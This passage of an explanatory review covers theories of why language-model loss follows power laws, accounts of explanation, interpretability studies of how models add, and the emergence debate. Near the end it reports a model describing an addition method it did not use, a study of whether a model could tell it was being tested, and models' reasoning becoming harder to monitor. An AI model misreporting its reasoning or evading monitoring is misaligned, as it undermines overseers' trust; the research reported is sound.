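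Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial problem that satisfies their assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of 1s in three particular places of a 100-digit binary string is odd or even. Networks with a single hidden layer went from failing to solving each subtask over a narrow range of sizes, while the average loss followed a power law.

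Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens of real text. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several. They call the latter "polygenic", after traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that predicting them takes several quanta. This explanation keeps the theory consistent with the data but makes it harder to refute, because a gradual curve could come from many small steps or from none. They say their riskiest assumption was probably that discreteness is universal.

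"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tried to count the quanta. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Under the theory, group sizes should follow a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That uncertainty allows a loss exponent from about 0.04 to 0.44, a range wide enough to include both Kaplan's and Chinchilla's exponents for model size.

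If a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn each quantum, the quantization model predicts that the exponent for data is α/(α + 1), which is always smaller than the exponent for parameters. Sharma and Kaplan note that the measured exponent for data is almost always slightly larger than the one for parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, and proposes a variant in which the two exponents are equal.

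Better evidence for hidden steps comes from following a model through training. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the change in each example's loss among the directions in which the parameters moved, then grouped examples with similar histories. They tried this on a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping by ordinary loss separated the examples by digit position, while grouping by the split loss also picked out the examples that require carrying, a skill that could not be seen in the ordinary loss curves.

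This shows that one example's loss can combine several separate improvements, as the idea of polygenic tokens requires. It is weaker evidence that each improvement was abrupt, because Kangaslahti and colleagues place a breakthrough where a curve's change accelerates most, and every curve has such a point, even a gradual one. The changes also occurred over time within one model, so they don't directly show what happens between models of different sizes.

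### Features that share the same space

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute the power law to the way models fit many features into fewer dimensions. At each position in a text, a transformer represents what it has computed as a list of *m* numbers, where *m* is the model's width. Researchers think of a feature, such as a word or a concept, as a direction in this *m*-dimensional space. Only *m* directions can be at right angles to one another, but a model with a width of a few thousand has to represent more than 50,000 tokens and many concepts. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

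For example, three arrows of length 1 in a plane are as far apart as possible at angles of 120 degrees. The overlap between any two, measured by their dot product, is −1/2, and its square is 1/4. When there are many more arrows than dimensions, the smallest achievable squared overlap in *m* dimensions is close to 1/*m*, or 0.001 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.0005 in 2,000. If the loss from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, doubling the width halves that loss.

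Liu and colleagues tested this in a toy model that compresses a list of up to 10,240 features into *m* numbers and then tries to recover the list. Each feature is active with a set frequency. By changing a training setting called weight decay, they controlled how many features the model stored:

- With weak superposition, the model stored the most common features cleanly and dropped the rest. The loss depended on the total frequency of the dropped features, as in the quantization model, and followed a power law only if the frequencies did.
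- With strong superposition, the model stored every feature and the features overlapped. The loss fell roughly as 1/*m* whether the frequencies declined exponentially, as a power law or in a straight line. The exponent rose above 1 only when the frequencies were very unequal.

They then examined four families of open models, GPT-2, OPT, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model has an output matrix with one row of numbers per token. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as *m* to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, the exponent was −0.88 ± 0.06.

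The overlap result supports the theory less than it seems to, because rows pointing in random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. The loss result is more informative, although the fit allowed a separate constant for each model family and test text. The toy model also leaves out the transformer's layers, where most of the computation happens. Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, since developers seem to scale models that large mainly by adding layers.

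A later paper, *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), adds terms for depth and training time. Liu and Gore argue that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth because many layers make similar corrections whose errors average out. They propose an exponent of 1/3 for training time. Together, these give an exponent of 1/3 for model size at the best ratio of width to depth, and 1/6 for compute. The compute exponent, about 0.167, lies between the 0.154 and 0.178 implied by the two sets of Chinchilla constants.

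The exponent of 1/3 comes from the softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. To put nearly all the probability on one option, training has to make the scores very large. If β is their typical size, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/β. Training increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of that loss, and so to 1/β². As a result, β grows as the cube root of time, and the loss falls as the inverse cube root of time. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) reports this growth in Pythia's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use, but not in its output layer.

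Under superposition, interference among the same features declines gradually as models get wider. Even a gradual decline can change what a model writes if it moves the correct token from second most likely to most likely.

### Why small models forget rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, take the power law as given and ask what larger models learn that smaller ones don't. They start from the Chinchilla formula, in which unlimited text removes the data term but leaves the parameter term. With the published constants, a model with one billion parameters could never get below a loss of 2.04, whereas Chinchilla reaches 1.94 with limited text. Matching Chinchilla would take at least about 3 billion parameters, or about 11 billion with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. If the formula holds with unlimited data, a small model never learns some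 of what the text contains, however long it trains.

Huang and colleagues trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, each with several features of decreasing importance. They prove that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance. Suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five utilities are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's first is 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore keeps only the common task's features, and it needs room for a fifth to keep one from the rare task.

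A small network can represent a rare task, and could learn it if it trained on nothing else. In mixed training data, however, examples of common tasks keep adjusting the same parameters, so the network loses the little it learns from one rare example before the next one arrives. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well enough that they produce only weak adjustments, so it keeps what it learns from each rare example and builds on it.

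Huang and colleagues checked this in ordinary pretraining. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of text and inserted examples of two invented tasks. One task was to compare two tokens by a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. The examples' frequency ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned much rarer versions of the tasks and could also solve examples that weren't in the training data.

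In another experiment, the researchers kept the total number of examples fixed but changed the spacing. The models did worse with 100 examples every 100 batches than with one in every batch. Adjustments from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the comparison task in the 20-million-parameter model, but the average overlap was almost zero in the one-billion-parameter model. These experiments are unusually direct because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect, but they covered only two artificial tasks and no model above 4 billion parameters.

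On this account, each feature has a threshold, the minimum network width needed to keep it. The ability to do a task could therefore appear abruptly if the task depends on one essential feature, but would improve gradually if it depends on many.

### Where the accounts differ

| Account | What sets the exponent for model size | What a larger model gains | Does it imply sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
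| Data manifold | Dimension of the data | Finer detail | No |
| Quantization | Frequencies of skills | More skills | Yes, for every skill |
| Superposition | Geometry of overlapping features | Less interference | No |
| Rare tasks | Frequency and importance of features | Rarer features | Yes for features, not always for tasks |

If the exponent comes from the data manifold or from the frequencies of skills, changing the training data should change the exponent. Under strong superposition, changing the data should mostly affect the power law's constant factor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers on real text and on progressively simpler imitations of it. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for dataset size stayed near 0.5. This counts against a universal exponent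 for model size, although the transformers had only two layers and Liu and Gore's superposition theory concerns large, well-trained models.

The quantization model and the account of rare tasks both correctly predict that a smaller model can learn a task if the task becomes more common in the training text. The spacing experiment distinguishes the two theories. In the quantization model, learning a skill depends on how many examples the network has seen, and the gaps between them have no effect, but Huang and colleagues found that the gaps do matter.

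Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same network. Superposition concerns how a network stores features, and the quantization model concerns which skills the network has, so a network could acquire skills suddenly while interference among its features declined gradually. Huang and colleagues call their explanation complementary to others. But the mechanisms can't all determine the measured exponent. If one part of the loss falls as *N*^−0.4 and another as *N*^−0.08, the slowly falling part eventually makes up nearly all of the reducible loss, and the measured exponent approaches 0.08.

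### What a matching exponent shows

A power law in the loss does not prove that the frequencies of skills follow a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 randomly placed links. No power law appears in how often the walks visit each point or follow each link. The loss still fell as a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, and an exponential curve fitted less well. These exponents are much larger than those for language, so the experiment doesn't explain language models.

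The exponent also depends on how researchers fit it. The exponent for language was 0.076 in the manifold account and 0.083 in the quantization model. Both values come from treating the whole loss as a power law. The superposition study's value for Chinchilla, 0.35, comes from a formula that adds a constant floor to the power law. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, leaving out the floor can reduce the fitted exponent to less than half its correct value. With an exponent of 0.34, the manifold account would imply about 12 dimensions for language instead of 53, even further from the measured 90. The quantization model would predict a slope of −1.34 for its groups of tokens, and the measured −1.24 would fit that as well as it fits the original prediction of −1.08.

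Predicting an exponent from separate measurements is a stricter test of a theory. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does this for the exponent that relates loss to the amount of training data. The paper argues that more text lets a model detect weaker correlations, and so use words further back. The exponent then depends on how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance and how much each extra token of context helps to predict the next. The predicted exponents closely matched those of models trained on short children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, with no constant adjusted to fit.

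The test was not fully independent of the models, because Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate the value of extra context from the losses of trained models. According to Liu and Gore, the theory also gives lower exponents than Chinchilla's, 0.14 to 0.19 compared with 0.28 to 0.37. Liu and Gore suggest that the theory describes an early stage of training and that the softmax has the dominant effect later.

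Even an accurate prediction of this kind leaves part of the question unanswered, because the properties of language it relies on also need explaining. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling law from word frequencies, by way of how vocabulary grows in longer texts, but does not explain why language has these regularities. An accurate prediction also would not show whether models learn in steps. The average loss could follow the same curve whether a model started to use more distant words gradually or through a series of sudden improvements.

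## What a scaling law explains, and what only a mechanism would explain

A theory that derived the exponent from the statistics of language would explain the shape of the loss curve, but not how a model adds two numbers or finishes a proof. People use "explain" for both, and philosophers of science distinguish several meanings of the word.

### Three senses of "explain"

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. For example, Kaplan and colleagues' law implies a loss of 2.38 for a model with one billion parameters and enough text and training time, and on this view the deduction explains the loss. Explanation and prediction then have the same logical form, so OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss would count as an explanation once training finished.

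Deducing a fact from a law doesn't always explain it, because a deduction can run from effect to cause. We can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height and the angle of the sun. We can also calculate the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Likewise, a loss of 2.38 implies one billion parameters under Kaplan's formula, but the loss isn't the reason the model has that many.

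James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) avoids this by defining explanation through intervention. A cause explains an effect if changing the cause from outside would change the effect, and a good explanation shows by how much. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow because a taller flagpole casts a longer one. The shadow's length doesn't explain the height, because the shadow also lengthens toward evening and the flagpole stays the same. The relation only has to hold over some range of interventions.

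Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a different kind of explanation in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). Biologists explain how one nerve cell signals to another by identifying the parts involved, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the result.

Robert Cummins argued in 2000 that many laws in psychology, which psychologists call "effects", are not explanations and need explaining themselves. In the McGurk effect, people who hear the sound "ba" while watching a mouth form "ga" often report hearing "da". We can use this regularity to predict what the next listener will report, but telling her that it was the McGurk effect explains little about why she heard "da". Scaling laws resemble effects in this respect, and the theories of the exponent are all attempts to explain the power law.

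### The gas law and the molecules behind it

The gas law and the kinetic theory of gases illustrate how a law relates to the mechanism that explains it. The law is *PV* = *NkT*, where *P* is pressure, *V* is volume, *N* is the number of molecules, *T* is temperature above absolute zero and *k* is a constant. Halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Robert Boyle published this relation between pressure and volume in 1662, about two centuries before physicists worked out the modern kinetic theory.

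Kinetic theory derives the law from moving molecules. Suppose a molecule of mass *m* bounces back and forth in a cubic box with sides of length ℓ, moving towards one wall at speed *v*.

1. Each bounce reverses the molecule's motion, which transfers a momentum of 2*mv* to the wall.
2. The molecule returns after travelling 2ℓ, so it hits the wall every 2ℓ/*v* seconds.
3. The average force is the momentum divided by the time, or *mv*²/ℓ.
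4. Dividing by the wall's area, ℓ², gives a pressure of *mv*²/*V*.

Adding up the contributions of *N* molecules gives *PV* = *N* times the average of *mv*². If that average equals *kT*, so that temperature measures the energy of the molecules' motion, the gas law *PV* = *NkT* follows.

The derivation also shows where the law should fail, and it gives a reason that nobody could have worked out from the formula alone. Real molecules take up space and attract one another, so a gas under very high pressure departs from the law.

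Gases that obey the same law can also differ in properties that the law doesn't include. At ordinary temperatures, warming one mole of helium by one degree in a sealed container takes about 12.5 joules, while the same amount of nitrogen takes about 20.8. Nitrogen takes more because its molecules are pairs of atoms, and some of the energy goes into making them rotate. Two language models with the same loss but different abilities would be a similar case.

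The comparison is limited because the motion of molecules explains both the gas law and the difference in heating, whereas a language model's scaling law and its abilities may have largely separate explanations. Researchers could discover why loss falls as a power law without learning how any model adds numbers, and vice versa.

### Why steady gains don't show how a model works

A common argument against reading too much into scaling laws can be set out in steps:

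1. A scaling law relates a model's loss to its parameters, training data and training compute.
2. A mechanistic explanation of how a model does a task has to identify the internal parts and operations that produce its answers.
3. A scaling law has no terms for those parts and operations.
4. Models with different parts and operations can fit the same law.
5. Therefore, someone could know the law, and see every forecast based on it come true, without knowing how any model does any task.

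The first three steps follow from the definitions, and most of the dispute is about step 4. A researcher probably can't work out the mechanism from the loss alone, because different internal arrangements could reach the same loss. The theories of the exponent support this view, since overlapping features and skills that arrive one at a time both produce power laws. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) also found direct evidence in small networks. Similar transformers trained on the same arithmetic task could solve it by two different algorithms, which they called the Clock and the Pizza.

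People can't tell from the curve whether larger models have new mechanisms. The philosopher Havlík (2025) goes further in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*. He describes modern AI as "creation without understanding", because engineers know the arithmetic of every artificial neuron but can't derive the whole network's behaviour from it. He takes this as a sign that the abilities are genuinely emergent, like some phenomena in physics and biology. But such a derivation may still be possible even though nobody has managed it, and researchers have since traced a few simple abilities to particular neurons.

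### Laws that support interventions

One reply to the argument draws on Woodward's account, under which a law explains something if it correctly predicts what would happen under an intervention, even if nobody knows the mechanism. Scaling laws meet this condition. When Hoffmann and colleagues moved compute from parameters to text, the loss fell, as their law predicted. So we explain why Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher when we say that DeepMind gave it more text and fewer parameters.

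The reply also weakens the comparison with psychology. Changing the video changes what the listener hears, so the McGurk effect does explain why she heard "da" and not "ba". She heard "da" because the mouth in the video formed "ga". The effect doesn't explain how her brain combined the sound and the picture.

Scaling laws help explain a model's loss, within the range of methods and text where they hold. They don't explain why a model can add six months to August but fails to add twenty months to October. Changing the law's three inputs wouldn't isolate the cause. To find it, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see how its performance on that task changes.

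Research on mechanisms uses the same logic as Woodward's account, but with different variables. Researchers change the activity of particular components after training, whereas a developer using a scaling law changes quantities chosen before training. Which explanation is better depends on whether the question is about the loss or about how the model produces an answer.

### Induction heads and a bump in the training curve

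A transformer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are groups of artificial neurons that process the information at a single position. Researchers test whether a part matters by replacing its output, either with zero or an average (ablation) or with its output on a different prompt (patching).

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose that a story introduces a character called Tavish Quorn, and that the name "Tavish" appears again a page later. Two heads in successive layers can work together to predict "Quorn":

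1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quorn" carries the record "Tavish".
2. At the second "Tavish", the induction head searches the earlier text for a token with the record "Tavish".
3. It finds "Quorn" and raises the probability of that token.

The procedure depends only on the repetition, so it works for names that never appeared in the training text. Researchers can therefore detect induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice.

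Loss usually falls smoothly over a training run, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports a small bump early on. During the bump, induction heads formed and the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Models with a single layer, which can't combine two heads in the way induction heads require, had no bump.

Here a bump in the loss did coincide with a new mechanism. But the bump appears while one model is training, and a scaling law compares the final losses of many models. Each model may have passed its bump long before training ended, so the final losses can still lie on a smooth curve.

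Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning, which is learning from the prompt without any change to the parameters. They considered the evidence strong for small attention-only models, but for large models with MLPs they relied on "mainly correlational evidence, which could be confounded".

The caution was justified. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the prompt demonstrates. If a prompt gives ten pairs of words and their opposites, for example, these heads produce something like the instruction "give the opposite". Yin and Steinhardt measured how well 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, learned 19 tasks from ten examples each.

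Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on these tasks, even when the strongest induction heads stayed in place. Removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy only slightly. In models with more than a billion parameters, the drop was about the same as from removing heads at random.

Much of the disagreement came from the measure. The 2022 work compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. Induction heads do affect that difference in all but the smallest models, but it turned out to be a poor guide to how well a model learns a task from examples, which is the ability most people had in mind. By using an average over tokens, researchers had found a real mechanism, but not the main one behind that ability.

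Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, while none changed in the other direction. They suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

### An algorithm for adding on a circle

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete early account of a learned algorithm. It examines a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered these correctly but failed on the other pairs. After much more training, it learned to answer those too, a delay researchers call grokking.

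Nanda and colleagues found that the network placed the numbers around circles and added their angles. On a clock face with 12 positions, for example, each step is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or position 2.

One circle isn't precise enough to separate 113 numbers. If the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct one, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network therefore used several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers. On a circle where that angle is 20/113 of a full turn, the neighbours score only 0.44. Adding the scores from several circles makes the correct answer stand out.

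The study also showed that the circular algorithm had been growing for some time during the long delay before accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped. The jump came as the network lost the answers it had memorised. Accuracy alone did not reveal this growth, but Nanda and colleagues could measure it once they knew what to look for.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else, so the mechanisms they use for it are harder to isolate. Several teams have studied how the models answer a prompt such as "36+59=" without writing any intermediate steps, and the teams' accounts differ.

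In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four models, including two sizes of Llama 3, do arithmetic with what they call a "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the probability of answers that fit it. For the prompt "226−68=", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to other features of the two numbers. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them raise the probability of 158.

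Only about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5%, were necessary. A classification program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of heuristic. Removing the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. In Pythia, the heuristics accumulated gradually during training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism.

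Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in three models of similar size, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. The models represented each number by its position on several circles and along a line, a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add, the models appear to combine angles, much as the small network did. For 36 + 59, the calculation would look like this:

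| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

On the largest circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The smaller circles rule those answers out.

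Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this account mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Replacing the activity of important neurons with values calculated from the helix preserved about 75% of the performance. But they couldn't isolate the algorithm's central step, which combines the two angles. The account also fitted Llama less well than it fitted the other models.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features, many of them easy to interpret, replaced the MLP neurons. They then traced which features influenced which, and checked the main connections by changing the original model. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised table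 in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When a user asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues found no trace of that method in the calculation. The model had learned from text written by people how to explain addition, separately from learning how to add.

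The memorised table also helped the model with text that contained no explicit sum, such as predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, and adding 36 to it gives a year that ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the table's entry for 6 and 9 with the entry for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

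Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found this kind of reuse at the level of single neurons. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model converted August to 8, calculated 8 + 6 = 14 and converted 14 to February, although it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places around it. When they transferred the model's internal result for "6+8=" into a question about months, it answered "February".

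The addition depended on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer's MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons formed separate groups for circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or more numbers, and all the tasks used them.

The result also explains some of the model's mistakes. When the model wrongly answered which month comes twenty months after October, it had often correctly calculated 30 internally but failed to convert 30 to June. A score on such questions would not distinguish this error from an inability to add.

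These accounts are more similar than they first appear. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 could be one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics or part of a circle that repeats every ten numbers. Claude's combination of a rough estimate and an exact last digit resembles the combination of large and small circles in the other models. The accounts still differ on how the neurons are organised. Nikankin and colleagues see a loose collection of rules and consider the circles part of a more complex mechanism, while the later work on Llama found that neurons work in groups, with each group calculating one remainder.

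The experiments don't fully settle this. Rotating the circles changed the answers to questions about months only when Feucht and colleagues made the circles ten times their normal size, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute. Nikankin and colleagues used larger numbers and four operations, and chose their categories of heuristics by eye. Even so, none of the models seems to store every answer separately or to add digit by digit and carry.

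### Whether larger models work differently

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) presents early evidence that large and small models may use the examples in a prompt differently. Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models of different sizes examples with reversed labels. For instance, a prompt might show favourable film reviews marked "negative" and hostile ones marked "positive", followed by a new review to label. Small models mostly ignored the reversal and used the words in their ordinary sense, while the largest models followed it.

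The experiment shows a difference in behaviour, which could arise without a new mechanism. Suppose the ordinary meaning of a favourable review adds 3 points to the score for "positive", while the reversed examples add 2 points to "negative" in a small model and 4 points in a large one. The small model then answers "positive" and the large one "negative", although the same two influences determine both answers. Wei and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions made them rely more on the ordinary meanings, so size wasn't the only factor.

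Later studies looked inside models of different sizes:

| Study | Comparison | What changed with size |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and Steinhardt | 12 models, 70 million to 7 billion parameters | Function-vector heads became more important than induction heads |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters | The mechanism looked similar, but multiplication improved |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model | The larger model shared more features between languages |

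In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, the two kinds of head had similar effects on learning from examples, but the gap widened as models grew. A researcher who studied only the smallest model would therefore have given a misleading account of the largest, even though both models contained the same kinds of head.

The arithmetic comparison is closer to a case of both models using the same kind of mechanism. According to Nikankin and colleagues, the larger Llama answered 99% of multiplication problems correctly and the smaller one 84%, and both relied on a small set of neurons with recognisable heuristics. However, the larger model was worse at division, answering 73% correctly compared with the smaller model's 92%. Calling the mechanisms "similar" is also a broad description, since the two sets of heuristics could differ a great deal.

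The comparison across languages suggests that the larger model is organised differently. Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active for the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. In the middle layers, many features responded to the meaning whatever the language. Anthropic puts the proportion of shared features at more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model. A model that handles "the opposite of small" with the same features in every language can apply what it learned in one language to another.

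This result complicates one explanation of why models reuse their parts. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the work on months, suggests that a network uses the same parameters for related tasks because it has a limited number of them. That limit should matter less as models grow. If larger models reuse their parts more, they probably also benefit in some other way, such as by making better predictions on material that is rare in any one language.

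So far, researchers have mostly seen familiar components become more accurate, change in relative importance or serve more purposes as models grow, with less evidence of components that exist only above a certain size. But these comparisons cover a few tasks, and the open models in them have at most 70 billion parameters. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that even for addition, models may learn different algorithms at different scales. We can't infer from these studies how models proved open conjectures in 2026.

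### How far interpretability has come

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Its methods can identify a mechanism and confirm it by experiment, but only in a limited range of cases. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It also takes as given which tokens each attention head attends to, so it can't explain why a head attends to one earlier token and not another.

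Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it was replacing "ambitious reverse-engineering" with work on specific problems and measurable results. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and had earlier worked out the algorithm for modular addition, discussed the reasons in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). One of his examples is a study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. The useful tool was a simple difference between two sets of internal activity, and the study didn't need a nearly complete account of the model.

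*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text have made more progress. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

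The change is partly a response to what newer models can do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, the text they write explains less of how they reach their answers.

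One current tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the activity in a model's middle layers is likely to lead to. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary results for an improved version, the J++ lens. It fits a separate estimate to each cluster of similar activity and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate results in a model's reasoning. Such a lens might show that a model has reached 14 on the way from August to February. Finding the neurons that calculated the 14 would still take experiments like those on Llama.

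## Whether sudden new abilities are real

Researchers comparing the internal parts of models have so far found few components that exist only in models above a certain size. But benchmark scores gave many researchers the impression that some abilities appear suddenly, because on some tasks models did no better than guessing until a larger one did well. Researchers called such abilities emergent, and they still disagree about whether the jumps come from the models or from the way people score them. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested.

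### Four meanings of "emergent"

The word can make at least four claims about an ability:

- Absent at small scale: larger models can do the task and smaller ones can't.
- Sudden: performance rises over a narrow range of scale.
- Unpredicted: nobody could have extrapolated it from smaller models.
- Qualitatively new: the larger model works differently inside.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Water boils suddenly, but anyone who knows the air pressure can predict the temperature at which it will boil. A tadpole turns into a frog gradually, but the frog breathes and moves in new ways.

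Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would keep the word for something close to the last meaning. In complexity science, which studies how many interacting parts produce collective behaviour, a system shows emergence when a new and shorter description predicts what it does without tracking every part. To predict the flow of a fluid, for example, an engineer needs bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, and can ignore the position of each molecule. The change doesn't have to be abrupt. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

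| Condition | What it would mean in a language model |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description |
| Criticality | The organisation changes rapidly at some point, as in a phase transition |
| Compression | The model uses compact internal summaries of its data |
| Novel bases | The model finds a small set of building blocks that encode many regularities |
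| Generalisation | What the model learned for one task works on others |

Krakauer and colleagues also warn that test scores alone can't establish emergence in systems that learn. The atoms in a quartz crystal are simple, so its ability to turn pressure into voltage must come from how they combine. But training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit a vast body of human text, so the structure of an impressive answer may come from that text. Abrupt improvement isn't enough to show emergence either, since nobody would call a program emergent because it starts running when its last loop is added.

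### The abilities that seemed to appear at once

Most of the debate concerns the first three meanings, which Jason Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) combined in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. (Jerry Wei, of the experiment with reversed labels, is a different person.) They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and inferred that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a chart of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs well above chance.

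"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected published results on eight tasks from five families of models: GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. Each prompt contained at most a few worked examples. MMLU, in the table below, is the set of exam questions in 57 subjects that DeepMind used to compare Chinchilla with Gopher.

| Task | Family | Parameters when the ability appeared | Training compute (FLOP) |
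|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people often err | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
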